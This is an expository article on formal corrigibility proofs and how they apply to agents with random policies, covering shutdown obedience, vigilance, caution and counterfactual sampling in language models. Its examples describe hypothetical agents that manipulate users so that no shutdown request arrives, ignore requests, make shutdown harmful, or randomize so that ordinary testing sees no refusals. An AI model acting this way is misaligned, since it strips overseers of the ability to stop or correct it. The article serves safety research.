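# Deterministic and stochastic policies in formal corrigibility and counterfactual objectives

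## Background: policies, chance and shutdown

Corrigibility is the property of accepting correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people who request them. Since the 2010s, AI safety researchers have tried to define it mathematically and to prove that agents of certain designs meet the definition. Their proofs describe an agent by its policy, the rule that determines what the agent does given what it has observed. Many assume the policy is a fixed function, so that the same observations always lead to the same action. Many real agents, however, can act differently on the same observations. A language model, for instance, normally samples its output from a probability distribution.

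Suppose a team proves that its agent stops whenever a person asks it to, but the version it deploys chooses by a random draw and stops only 99 times in 100. The deployed version does not meet the proved guarantee, so the team needs to know what weaker guarantee, if any, still follows from the proof.

Strictly, nothing. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define the relevant condition, obedience, as

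P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

Here H is the human's request, where 0 means a request to shut down, and S is the system's status, where 0 means it has shut down. The expression do(H = 0) denotes an intervention that sets the request to "shut down" from outside and leaves everything upstream of it unchanged. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent which meets this condition and two others gives the human an expected utility of at least zero, the neutral level. The deployed agent has 0.99 where the condition requires 1, so the theorem no longer applies to it.

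A weaker guarantee may still hold, but it needs a separate proof. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives one for a one-round game in which an assistant can act, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. The paper's first theorem is an exact result that every optimal policy waits for approval and sends only true messages. The second allows for a learned objective and an imperfect planner, and bounds the probability of a failure by C × ε. Here ε is the planner's shortfall plus four times the worst error in the learned objective, and C gets smaller as the designer widens the gap between the weights on safety and the weight on the task. The second theorem may therefore cover an agent that fails one time in a hundred, which the first excludes.

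### Corrigibility and counterfactual objectives

The term comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. Their worry was that an agent which maximizes almost any goal has a reason to resist correction, since it will usually achieve more of the goal if it keeps running with the goal intact. Their informal account of a corrigible agent has four parts:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
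2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least tells the programmers.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems, so any agent it creates must be corrigible too.

Probability does not appear in the list. Only the third item, which contains the phrase "tends to", obviously allows for an agent that does the right thing most of the time.

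Soares and colleagues then built a small model. The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. Both times it takes the action with the highest expected utility, so it can randomize only between actions that tie exactly. The value of being shut down is hard to set. If it is too low, the agent has a reason to keep people away from the button, and if it is too high, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming.

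One response is to give the agent a counterfactual objective, which scores actions by what would happen in a hypothetical case instead of the actual one. For example, the designer might score each action by what it would achieve if no shutdown request could take effect. The score then doesn't depend on whether a request actually arrives, so the agent gains nothing by blocking or provoking one.

Soares and colleagues examined an early scheme called utility indifference, which compensates the agent for shutdown so that it expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. They proved that, until it sees the button, such an agent behaves exactly like one that believes the button will not be pressed. Suppose the agent gets 10 units of utility if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever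 the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent expects 10 and builds the arm.

The scheme fails because it conditions on the button staying unpressed, which selects the lucky cases. Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might repair it. An intervention holds the button unpressed from outside without affecting the coin, so the arm is worth 5, the same as watching. Carey and Everitt describe a later scheme along these lines, causal indifference. By their account, it also gives the agent a reason to stay ready for shutdown and to avoid building incorrigible subagents, but no reason to keep the human properly informed. The agent may still choose the arm, because both options are worth 5 and the objective alone does not determine which one it takes.

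### Decision processes and three kinds of policy

The standard setting for questions about policies is the Markov decision process. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines it by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each such step, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to fix the odds of what comes next, whatever happened earlier. In the ordinary version the agent sees the state it is in. It tries to maximize

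E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E stands for the expected value: the average over all the ways things could go, each weighted by its probability.

In its most general form, a policy takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and returns a probability for each action. Three kinds of policy matter for what follows. An agent with only two actions, stop and continue, illustrates them at the moment it receives a shutdown request.

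- A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same observations. Example: on a request, stop.
- A stochastic policy gives a probability for each action and draws one at each decision. Example: on every request, stop with probability 0.99 and continue with probability 0.01.
- A mixed policy makes one random draw at the start, which selects a deterministic policy, and the agent follows that policy throughout. Example: with probability 0.99 the agent is one that always stops, and with probability 0.01 it is one that never does.

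The support of a policy at a given point is the set of actions with nonzero probability there. The deterministic agent's support contains only stop, and the stochastic agent's contains both actions, however small the probability of the second.

The stochastic and mixed agents are indistinguishable on a single request, but they behave differently over many. Suppose the agent goes back to work after each shutdown and receives a hundred requests in all. The stochastic agent draws independently each time, so it obeys every request with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The mixed agent obeys every request with probability 0.99 and otherwise obeys none. Which agent is worse depends on whether the danger is a single refusal or an agent that nobody can ever stop.

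A stochastic policy can imitate the mixed one if the agent has a memory. The agent chooses at random on the first request and repeats that choice from then on. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, cite the general result, Kuhn's theorem from game theory. By this theorem, stochastic and mixed policies can achieve the same performance when an agent remembers everything it has seen and done.

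### Why theorists assume a fixed choice

Carey and Everitt assume that every decision rule is deterministic, noting that stochastic policies "would unnecessarily complicate our analysis". The assumption is reasonable because, as Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) recall in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, every Markov decision process with a single objective and rewards that add up over time has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

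The reason takes a few lines. Write π(a|s) for the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and Q(s, a) for the value of taking that action and following the policy afterwards. The value of being in the state is then, in the form that Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) give in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*,

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s, a) ≤ max Q(s, a),

with the sum and the maximum both running over actions. The probabilities are weights that add up to one, so the sum is an average, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. Suppose that stopping is worth 10 and continuing is worth 6 (made-up numbers). The agent that stops 99 times in 100 gets 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 6 = 9.96. It would gain 0.04 by giving up the draw and always stopping.

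That argument covers a single decision. To extend it to a sequence, Grand-Clément's proof starts from the best achievable value v(s) of each state s. These values solve the Bellman equation, in which v(s) is the maximum, over the available actions, of the expected immediate reward plus the discount factor γ times the expected value of the next state. Suppose any policy, however much memory or randomness it uses, runs for one step from s and then receives the discounted value v of the state it reaches. By the averaging argument, its expected total is at most v(s). The same bound holds for any number of steps, and discounting shrinks the final term towards zero as that number grows, so the policy's expected total reward is at most v(s). A deterministic policy that always picks the same best action in each state achieves exactly v(s).

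The theorem guarantees that some deterministic policy is optimal, but stochastic policies may be optimal too. Grand-Clément gives the exact condition for policies that look only at the current state. Such a policy is optimal from every starting state if and only if, in each state, it gives positive probability only to best actions. So if the 99-in-100 agent is in an ordinary decision process and the chance lies in its own choice, either stopping and continuing have exactly the same value under its objective, or it is not choosing optimally when it receives a request. In the first case there are several optimal policies, so a proof about "the" optimal policy rests on the false assumption that there is only one. In the second, the agent does not meet the proof's assumption that it is optimal.

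Optimality from one particular starting state is weaker still, because it puts no condition on states the agent never reaches. An agent whose behaviour prevents any shutdown request from arriving can therefore be optimal from its starting state regardless of how it would respond to one. Carey and Everitt's definition avoids this problem by using do(H = 0), which imposes the request from outside.

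Randomizing between optimal policies at each move can produce a policy that is not optimal. In an example of Grand-Clément's, an agent makes two moves, choosing between the same two actions each time. It reaches the good end if it takes the same action twice and the bad end if it switches, so "always the first action" and "always the second action" are both optimal. An agent that chooses independently at each move, with even odds, reaches the bad end half the time. A mixed policy that picks one of the two optimal policies at random at the start and then follows it always reaches the good end.

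### Where the argument fails

Sinha and Mahajan trace the sufficiency of deterministic policies to two facts. Mixed policies do no better than deterministic ones when a single agent maximizes an expectation without constraints, and stochastic policies do no better than mixed ones when the agent remembers everything. Take away one of these conditions and the best policy may have to randomize:

- Constraints on expectations: under a single limit on an average cost, the best policy generally randomizes between two deterministic ones, a result of Beutler and Ross that *Duty-Cycled RSU Sleep Scheduling for Green V2I Corridors* (2026) applies to roadside radio units.
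- Forgotten or hidden information: when different states look alike to an agent without memory, its best policy may be to choose uniformly at random, as in an example from *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015).
- Opponents and predictors: if an adversary sets the odds against whatever policy the agent has picked, a fixed choice can be the worst one available, and in a two-action example of Grand-Clément's the best policy that ignores the past is an even draw.
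- Objectives that reward variety: under DReST, a reward function that pays less for repeating the same trajectory length, the value of a choice depends on how often the agent makes it, so there are no fixed values to average.

Hidden information can force an agent to randomize only if the agent also forgets some of its past observations or actions. Sinha and Mahajan point out that an agent which sees only part of the state, but remembers everything it has observed and done, still has a deterministic optimal policy. The presence of another player can force randomization only if there is also something like a conflict of interest. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a human and an AI system hold different information but share one payoff, and some deterministic pair of policies is optimal for them.

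The constraint is the one most likely to surprise a designer of shutdown rules. If the designer requires only that the agent stop in at least 99 cases out of 100, and the objective values continuing more than stopping, the designer should expect an optimal agent to stop in exactly 99.

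## Stating where the randomness enters

The first step in checking whether a guarantee covers a random agent is to find the agent's random draw in the model behind the proof. Carey and Everitt's model has none, because the agent's observations fix its decisions, although the world and the human can both be random. Adding one variable supplies the draw. Deciding how to connect that variable to the rest of the model is harder, because the connections affect some safety claims but not others.

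### The structural causal influence model

Carey and Everitt use a structural causal influence model, which is a diagram of causes and effects with equations attached. Structure variables describe the world and the people in it, decision variables are the agent's choices, and utility variables measure how well things went. Each structure or utility variable has a function that computes it from its direct causes and its own noise term. All the randomness comes from these noise terms, which are independent of one another. A decision variable has no function until the agent picks a policy, which supplies one.

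Their shutdown problem contains the chain

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U.

The agent makes a first decision D₁, the human makes the request H, the agent makes a second decision D₂, the system shuts down or doesn't (S), and the human receives utility U. The running example is a chatbot that maximizes how long a person talks to it. At D₁ it can shape the conversation so that the person doesn't ask it to leave, and at D₂ it can ignore the request and open a new chat window.

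Let ε denote one complete draw of all the noise terms. Given a policy, ε determines the value of every variable. The intervention do(H = 0) replaces the human's function with the constant 0 and recomputes everything downstream using the same ε. The probability of an event is the total probability of the draws on which it happens. Because ε stays the same when H changes, we can also compare two values of H on a single draw.

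### Adding a private coin

Carey and Everitt cite *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) when they remark that stochastic policies would complicate their analysis, but that paper allows such policies. It gives every variable a noise term, including decisions, and defines a policy as a deterministic function of the agent's observations and the decision's own noise. Carey and Everitt's later definition omits the decision's noise term. *Discovering Agents* (2022) and *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) both keep it.

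The standard repair is to put the randomness back as an explicit noise term. For an agent that stops 99 times in 100, the noise term can be a whole number from 1 to 100, each equally likely, with the rule "on a request, stop unless the number is 100". The rule is deterministic, but the agent behaves as before because the number is random. The noise term needs enough possible values to produce the desired probability. Everitt and colleagues fix the distribution of the noise before the agent chooses a policy and allow it only finitely many values, so an agent whose noise term is a single fair coin flip can stop only with probability 0, 0.5 or 1.

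Making the number a structure variable that the agent observes gives the same result. Carey and Everitt's definitions then need no change, because a shutdown problem may contain extra variables and the agent's rule is again a deterministic function of its observations. Their theorems therefore apply to agents that randomize. An agent that chooses at random how to do its job can satisfy all their conditions if it stops on every request, but the 99-in-100 agent still fails the obedience condition.

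### One coin or several, hidden or visible

A shutdown problem has two decisions, so the modeller must choose whether to randomise them with separate noise terms, which gives a stochastic policy, or with a shared random variable, which gives a mixed policy. The shared variable has to be added to the graph with an arrow to each decision, because each noise term directly affects only one variable.

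The choice can hide disobedience from a tester. Suppose a human always wants to shut the agent down and will ask unless the agent manipulates them. The agent manipulates the human half the time and is disposed to ignore requests half the time.

- With one shared coin, the agent on heads manipulates the human and would ignore a request, and on tails does neither. Every request that arrives comes on tails, and the agent obeys it. A tester who watches ordinary runs sees no refusals.
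- With two independent coins, a request arrives in half the runs and the agent ignores half of those requests. The tester sees a refusal in a quarter of all runs.

The probability of shutdown under do(H = 0) is 0.5 in both cases, because the intervention forces a request whether the coin lands heads or tails.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox et al., 2023) proves a version of Kuhn's theorem for influence diagrams. If an agent has perfect recall (it remembers everything it has seen and done), then for every mixed policy there is a policy with independent draws that gives the same joint distribution over all the variables. In the example, an agent that remembers D₁ can toss a coin at D₁ and then ignore requests only if it chose manipulation. An agent that has forgotten D₁ cannot do this if someone forces a request, because it cannot tell which choice it made.

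Two policies can produce the same distribution on ordinary runs even though only one guarantees obedience. Suppose an agent manipulates the human on heads but obeys every request it gets. On ordinary runs it behaves just like the agent with the shared coin, since on heads no request arrives and both agents carry on. Under do(H = 0), which forces a request, it shuts down with probability 1, while the agent with the shared coin shuts down with probability 0.5. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) states a safer form of the theorem, in which the two policies produce the same outcomes against every possible behaviour of the other players. If the model treats the human as a player, forcing a request is one of those behaviours, so the two policies must agree there too.

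The modeller must also decide whether the human sees how the coin lands before making a request. This affects vigilance, which requires the human to ask for shutdown whenever continuing is worse in expectation than stopping, given what they know. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin at D₁ and adopts a plan worth −12 to the human on heads and +10 on tails, with shutdown worth 0. If the result is hidden, the plan is worth −1 on average, so a vigilant human always asks for shutdown and gets 0. If the result is visible, the human needs to ask only on heads and gets 5 on average. This fits Carey and Everitt's observation that a better-informed human can be vigilant with fewer requests.

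If the values are −10 and +12 instead, the average is +1. A human who can't see the coin and never asks for shutdown then counts as vigilant, even though half the plans are harmful, but the same human fails the test whenever the coin is visible and lands heads. So a claim that an agent "ensures vigilance" is incomplete without specifying whether the model has an arrow from the coin to H.

### What the agent would have done

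Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, recall Judea Pearl's distinction between three levels of causal question. The first concerns association, or which things tend to occur together. The second concerns intervention, such as how often the agent stops if we force a request. The third is counterfactual and concerns one particular past run. For example, if the agent was told to continue and did, would it have stopped had it been told to stop?

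To answer a counterfactual question, one works out which noise draws fit the observed run, changes the instruction, and recomputes the outcome on those same draws. The answer therefore depends on how the agent's rule uses its coin, which this section calls the wiring. Take an agent that continues with probability 0.5 whatever the instruction:

| Wiring | On "continue" | On "stop" | Chance of shutdown under do(H = 0) | Given that it continued on "continue", chance it would have stopped on "stop" |
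|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coin, same reading | continues on heads | continues on heads | 0.5 | 0 |
| One coin, opposite reading | continues on heads | continues on tails | 0.5 | 1 |
| A separate coin for each instruction | continues if the first coin is heads | continues if the second coin is heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent that uses another random draw to choose between the first two wirings can produce any value from 0 to 1. No behavioural test can tell these agents apart, because each run shows the response to only one instruction. They all have the same obedience under do(H = 0).

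Hammond and colleagues point out that infinitely many deterministic functions typically fit a given stochastic rule, and that the choice between them can change counterfactual answers. They propose independent coins for different sets of observations, as in the third row of the table, because an agent with a stochastic policy is naturally understood to make a fresh draw in each situation. They acknowledge that other constructions would have the same properties.

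*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) describes a different convention, monotonicity, which epidemiologists have used. It assumes that a treatment that makes an outcome at least as likely on average never prevents that outcome in an individual case. The instruction doesn't change the 50-50 agent's chance of stopping, so under monotonicity it can't change the result of any single draw, as in the first row. Two published conventions therefore give different answers, 0.5 and 0, to the same question about the same agent.

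How much this matters depends on how random the agent is. Let a be the probability that it continues on "continue", and b the probability that it stops on "stop". The probability that one draw produces both responses is at least a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b. Dividing by a gives the possible range for the last column of the table:

max(0, a + b − 1) / a ≤ P(would have stopped, given that it continued) ≤ min(a, b) / a.

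With a = b = 0.5, the range is 0 to 1. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.99, it is about 0.989 to 1, so the wiring hardly matters. An agent that meets the obedience condition has b = 1, so the answer is 1 under every wiring.

Where the randomness enters also matters when someone investigates a rare failure. Suppose an agent refuses 1 per cent of requests in each of two wordings, and it has just refused one in the first wording. The probability that it would also have refused the second wording can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on where the randomness enters. An investigator therefore cannot determine from refusal rates alone whether the wording caused the refusal.

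### Which safety conditions depend on the wiring

A condition can depend on the wiring only if it compares two cases on the same noise draw. Obedience concerns only the case with a forced request. Vigilance and caution (the condition that stopping does no harm in expectation) involve only averages, which the modeller can compute separately, so none of the three conditions depends on the wiring.

Everitt and colleagues define a policy as responding to a variable, such as a shutdown button, if changing the variable changes the decision on at least one draw. The 50-50 agent therefore fails to respond to its instruction under the first wiring but responds under the other two, although all three wirings produce the same behavior in every test. Their main concept, the response incentive, avoids this problem because it requires every optimal policy to respond, and the set of all policies already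 includes every wiring that the coin allows.

Carey and Everitt's Definition 13 also applies to each draw ε separately. It is part of a theorem about what happens when the human's values and behaviour change together. Under the definition, a change preserves vigilance if the human remains vigilant on every draw on which they were vigilant before.

How the agent's random draw enters the model makes no difference here. The agent makes its first decision, D₁, before the request, and the change affects only the human's request and utility. For any given draw, the agent therefore has the same observations at D₁ and makes the same choice before and after the change. Its second decision may differ, but vigilance depends on that decision only through an average.

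When the human's behavior is random, however, the rate at which they request shutdown does not determine whether a change satisfies the definition of preserving vigilance. Suppose that in some situation that calls for shutdown, the human flips a coin and asks for it only on heads. After the change, they still ask half the time. The change preserves vigilance if they still ask on heads, but not if they now ask only on tails, because they are no longer vigilant on heads.

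The theorem's guarantee still holds for a policy that ensures vigilance with probability 1. The human is then vigilant on every possible draw before the change, so the definition requires only that they are vigilant on every possible draw afterwards, however the draws are matched. But relaxing the theorem to cover a human who is vigilant 99 per cent of the time will require specifying the human's source of randomness as well as the agent's.

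### Holding the noise fixed in a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A neural network computes a probability for each possible next token, and a separate routine, the sampler, draws one. Ravfogel and colleagues note that the usual mathematical description of a language model doesn't specify the sampler's mechanism. Any mechanism with the right probabilities is enough to answer questions about rates, but answering a counterfactual question requires specifying a particular mechanism.

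Some mechanisms give strange answers. In an example of Oberst and Sontag's, four outcomes have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and an intervention changes these to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The sampler divides the line from 0 to 1 into one interval per outcome, draws a number, and returns the outcome whose interval contains it. Suppose it returned outcome 2, so the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. After the intervention, the same number gives outcome 3 if the intervals are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and outcome 4 if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3. Outcome 3 is an odd answer, because the intervention made it less likely and left outcome 2 as likely as before.

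Oberst and Sontag therefore propose a requirement that they call counterfactual stability. The outcome may switch from the observed one to another only if the intervention raised the other's probability by a larger factor. They prove that a sampler based on the Gumbel-max trick meets this requirement. Such a sampler chooses

token = argmax over t of [ log p(t) + g(t) ],

where p(t) is the network's probability for token t and g(t) is an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution. (One can generate such a number as −log(−log u), with u uniform between 0 and 1.) Each token then wins with exactly its own probability p(t). To ask what the model would have written after a different prompt, one keeps every g(t), recomputes every p(t) and takes the new winner, one token after another.

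*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates stability with two tokens, A and B, whose probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. If the sampler chose A, and a change of context raises A's probability to 0.7, the sampler must choose A again when given the same noise.

When there are only two options, such as one token for "stop" and another for "continue", the Gumbel-max rule amounts to comparing one random number with a cutoff, so the two responses agree as often as their probabilities permit. The method therefore always gives the lowest value in the range above for the probability that an agent that continued would have stopped, and the highest value for the probability that an agent that refused one wording would have refused the other. In the example with 1 per cent refusal rates, this second probability is 1, whereas independent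 coins give 0.01. An investigator who used the Gumbel-max method would conclude that the wording made no difference, entirely because of the choice of method.

The noise can be recorded during generation or inferred afterward. Chatzi and colleagues build the sampler themselves and save the state of its random number generator at each token. They need these saved states because regeneration begins partway through the text, and restarting with the same seed would reuse the noise from the opening of the text. Ravfogel and colleagues instead infer the noise from the finished text. Many noise values could have produced the same text, so they sample from the values that fit and get a distribution of possible counterfactuals.

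Chatzi and colleagues tested their method on answers that two models, each with about eight billion parameters, gave to 2,000 prompts. They replaced one token in an answer and regenerated what followed, either with the saved noise or with fresh noise. The saved noise gave text closer to the original across the settings they tried, but the models were still sensitive to small changes. When they renamed the captain in a short story, the next part stayed the same, but the story ended happily instead of sadly. Since the noise had not changed, the difference came from the model's probabilities.

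Ravfogel and colleagues used shared noise to study model edits, such as those meant to change how a model treats gender, and found that the edits also changed unrelated completions. A developer could use the same method to check whether training a model to accept shutdown changes anything else. How the noise selects outputs from a model's probabilities matters little for this purpose, because it affects which pairs of outputs the developer compares but not the average stop rate of either the old or the new model.

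Chatzi and colleagues cite an argument by Haugh and Singal that whether stability is suitable depends on the application, and that it sometimes permits the counterfactuals it was meant to exclude. Stability is also no longer guaranteed when the sampler considers only the most probable tokens, as many samplers do, although in the experiments the saved noise still kept the text closer to the original.

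The method also works on tokens, while safety questions are usually about actions. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that token-level counterfactuals of this kind always raise the probability of the token the model originally produced. Suppose one prompt labels "continue" as option A and "stop" as option B, and a second prompt swaps the labels. If the model answered A to the first prompt, the counterfactual raises the probability of A in the second, where A means "stop".

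In software, at least, a developer can check how the randomness enters rather than assume it. A developer who runs a Gumbel-max sampler and saves its random states can replay a run with a different instruction and see what that program would have produced. If the deployed sampler works differently, the Gumbel-max answer describes another program, which has the same stop rate but may have responded differently on that run.

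## Turning a certain shutdown guarantee into an approximate one

Most of Carey and Everitt's reasoning still applies to an agent that occasionally refuses a request, even though their theorems do not. This reasoning gives a weaker guarantee, which depends on how often the agent refuses and how much harm a refusal can do.

### What the exact theorems prove

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, gives the equations for the chatbot example. The person either values the conversation (V = 1) or doesn't (V = 0), with even odds. They ask the chatbot to leave if they don't value it, but a manipulated person asks for the opposite of what they want. The person's utility is

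U = S(2V − 1),

so a wanted conversation is worth 1, an unwanted one −1, and shutdown 0. A chatbot that never manipulates and always obeys gives the person 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.5.

Write U₀ for the utility the human would get if an intervention shut the system down, and k for everything the human knows when deciding whether to ask. Obedience, as before, requires shutdown with probability 1 under do(H = 0). The other two conditions are:

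- Vigilance: H = 0 whenever E[U | k] < E[U₀ | k]. The policy must ensure this with probability 1.
- Caution: E[U₀] ≥ 0.

Caution prevents an agent from avoiding shutdown by making itself indispensable. Without this requirement, an agent could inform the human fully and obey every request, yet create a situation where stopping it would do more damage than letting it run. A vigilant human would then have no reason to request shutdown.

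A policy that meets all three conditions has shutdown instructability and, by Carey and Everitt's Proposition 6, gives the human E[U] ≥ 0. The proof compares the policy with shutdown in each situation k. Where continuing would be worse, the vigilant human asks for shutdown and the obedient agent stops, so the human gets U₀. In every other situation, the policy is at least as good as shutdown on average. Averaging over the situations gives E[U] ≥ E[U₀], and caution ensures that E[U₀] ≥ 0.

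An agent might also stop at the right times without obeying anyone. Carey and Everitt call a policy shutdown aligned if it shuts the system down with probability 1 in every situation where continuing would be worse for the human than stopping. Their Proposition 9 is that every shutdown-instructable policy is shutdown aligned. The converse is false, and one counterexample is a chatbot that manipulates the person into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask. Because the two reversals cancel, the chatbot leaves exactly when the person wants it to and earns the same average of 0.5, although it disobeys every instruction.

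Theorem 10 gives conditions under which a shutdown-aligned agent ensures vigilance and obeys every shutdown request that arrives in ordinary runs. The agent must keep running in at least some cases, its decision must determine whether the system shuts down, and shutdown must do no harm on average. It must also be uncertain enough about the human's values that it can never rule out that a human who requests shutdown needs it. Carey and Everitt call the resulting property weak shutdown instructability, because the agent may still disobey requests that the human would never make.

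The last result, Theorem 14, concerns a human who changes their mind. A policy is non-obstructive if it does at least as well as shutdown, E[U] ≥ E[U₀], even after a change in what the human values and when they ask for shutdown. Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance. Non-obstruction doesn't require caution, so a non-obstructive agent may still make itself indispensable. Shutdown alignment isn't enough for non-obstruction, because the chatbot with the two reversals does worse than shutdown if the person comes to care only about being obeyed.

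### A small chance of disobedience

Suppose the agent disobeys a forced request with probability at most e, and that disobeying never leaves the human more than L worse off than shutdown would. Vigilance and caution still hold exactly. The proof of Proposition 6 then needs only one change. In the situations where continuing would be worse, the human still asks, and the agent still stops except on runs with a total probability of at most e. Each of those runs costs at most L, so

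E[U] ≥ E[U₀] − eL ≥ −eL.

For example, if e is 0.001 and L is 10,000, the human's expected utility is at least −10. If L is 10 million, e can be at most one in ten million to guarantee an expected utility of at least −1.

The floor can be far below the person's actual average utility. If the chatbot from the example ignores requests with probability e, the average is 0.5 − 0.5e, while the floor is −e. A guarantee about expected utility is much weaker than a guarantee of control, because even a chatbot that never leaves when asked gives an average of 0, which counts as beneficial by Carey and Everitt's definition.

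A designer can restore the original guaranteed floor of zero by making shutdown valuable enough that E[U₀] is at least eL. In the example with L = 10,000, shutdown would have to be worth at least 10 on average, perhaps because the agent hands over useful partial work when it stops.

The derivation uses only requests that the human actually makes, so e can also stand for the probability that, in an ordinary run, a request arrives and the agent ignores it. If the human asks in a tenth of runs and the agent ignores one request in 1,000, an ignored request occurs in one run in 10,000, and the floor rises from −10 to −1. The higher floor holds only while the human keeps asking at the same rate and in the same situations.

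Neither figure shows in which situations the agent refuses. An agent with e = 0.001 might refuse one request in a thousand in every situation, or it might refuse every request in one rare kind of situation and obey all the others. The floor is the same in both cases, but in the second, a human in that rare situation cannot stop the agent however often they ask. To exclude this, a designer has to limit the probability of disobedience separately for each situation k.

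Theorem 10 also has an approximate version. Suppose that whenever the agent receives a request, there is at least a 10 per cent chance, given what the agent has observed, that the human really needs it to stop. If the agent ignores requests in 1 per cent of runs, it must fail to stop when needed in at least 0.1 per cent of runs, because its random draw cannot depend on facts it hasn't observed. So an agent that fails to stop when needed in at most 0.1 per cent of runs can ignore requests in at most 1 per cent. An agent that is less uncertain about what the human needs can ignore more requests while remaining almost perfectly aligned.

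### When the human changes their mind

Theorem 14 has no such approximate version, because the equivalence fails for every e above zero. To prove that a disobedient policy is obstructive, Carey and Everitt pick a situation in which the agent sometimes ignores a forced request. They change the human's behaviour so that the human makes the request in that situation, and change the human's utility to −α whenever the agent ignores a request. As α grows, the policy's value falls without limit while the value of shutdown stays the same, so for some α the policy is worse than shutdown.

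Suppose that, after the change, the agent ignores a request in 0.1 per cent of runs and gives the human 5 in all the others, with shutdown worth 0. The human then gets 4.995 − 0.001α on average, which is worse than shutdown once α exceeds 4,995. If the agent ignores a request in only one run in a million, α has to exceed about 5 million. Making the agent more reliable raises the α at which it becomes obstructive, but as long as it sometimes ignores requests, a large enough α will make it obstructive.

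Carey and Everitt treat this as a justification for their strict definition. They say that even occasional disobedience, including disobedience to requests that never arise in ordinary runs, means that in some worlds the human gets negative utility because they fail to control the agent. They also acknowledge that ensuring vigilance with probability 1 is a strict requirement, and leave for future work the question of when existing methods come close enough to be safe in practice.

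One way to relax the theorem is to limit the stakes. Consider only changes under which ignoring a request costs the human at most L. The policy then satisfies

E[U] ≥ E[U₀] − eL

after every such change that preserves vigilance. The argument is the same as before, because do(H = 0) overrides whatever new rule the human follows for asking, and a change in the human's utility comes too late in the causal chain to affect whether the system stops. The probability e therefore stays the same.

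This version requires the probability of disobedience under a forced request, not just the rate in ordinary runs. An agent might ignore only requests that its current user never makes, such as requests to stop in the middle of a payment. Its rate of ignored requests in ordinary runs would be zero, but it would ignore every such request from a new user.

### A human who judges by averages, or misses the danger

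A vigilant human who can't see the agent's random draw judges the agent by its average outcome, which can be good even if the agent occasionally causes a disaster. Suppose an agent benefits the human by 1 with probability 0.99 and otherwise harms them by 50, and shutdown is worth 0. The average is 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49, so a vigilant human doesn't have to request shutdown, and wouldn't have to unless the possible loss exceeded 99. If the human sees the draw first, they stop the agent in the bad case and the average rises to 0.99. A designer who wants the human to catch rare losses therefore has to require disclosure of the draw as well as vigilance.

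Carey and Everitt assume that the utility function already includes any aversion to risk. If the human would accept as many as 120 certain losses of 1 to avoid the single large loss, that loss should be scored as 120 rather than 50. The average would then be −0.21, and vigilance would require the human to request shutdown.

The human may also simply fail to ask. Let q be the probability that a run reaches a situation in which vigilance requires a request and the human doesn't make one. If continuing in such a run also costs at most L, the harmful runs now include those where the human fails to ask as well as those where the agent ignores the request, so

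E[U] ≥ E[U₀] − (e + q)L.

With e = 0.001, q = 0.01 and L = 10,000, a cautious policy has a floor of −110. Making the agent perfectly obedient raises it only to −100. When people miss dangers more often than the agent disobeys them, work on informing people improves the guarantee more than further work on obedience. The agent also influences q, since its first decision determines much of what the human knows.

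Obedience alone can achieve little. In an example from Nayebi, an assistant always waits for approval and its overseer always approves. The action is worth −2 and shutdown −1, so the human gets −2 every time, even though the assistant defers perfectly. Here q is 1, L is 1 and E[U₀] is −1, so the formula's lower bound is also −2 and can't be raised without further assumptions.

### Shutdown that is harmless only on average

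Caution needs no relaxing to cover a random agent, because it is already a condition on an average. For the same reason, it permits more than a designer might expect. Suppose two deterministic policies both satisfy obedience and vigilance. Policy A earns a reward of 10, but shutting it down is worth −1 to the human. Policy B earns 2, and shutting it down is worth +1. Only B is cautious. Now let the agent toss a fair coin at the start and follow A on heads and B on tails:

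| Policy | Average reward | Average value of shutdown | Cautious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −1 | No |
| B | 2 | +1 | Yes |
| Even mixture of A and B | 6 | 0 | Yes |

The mixture passes although shutdown does harm half the time. It would also pass if the two shutdown values were −1,000 and +1,000. When the coin lands heads, the agent has made shutting it down harmful, which caution was meant to prevent.

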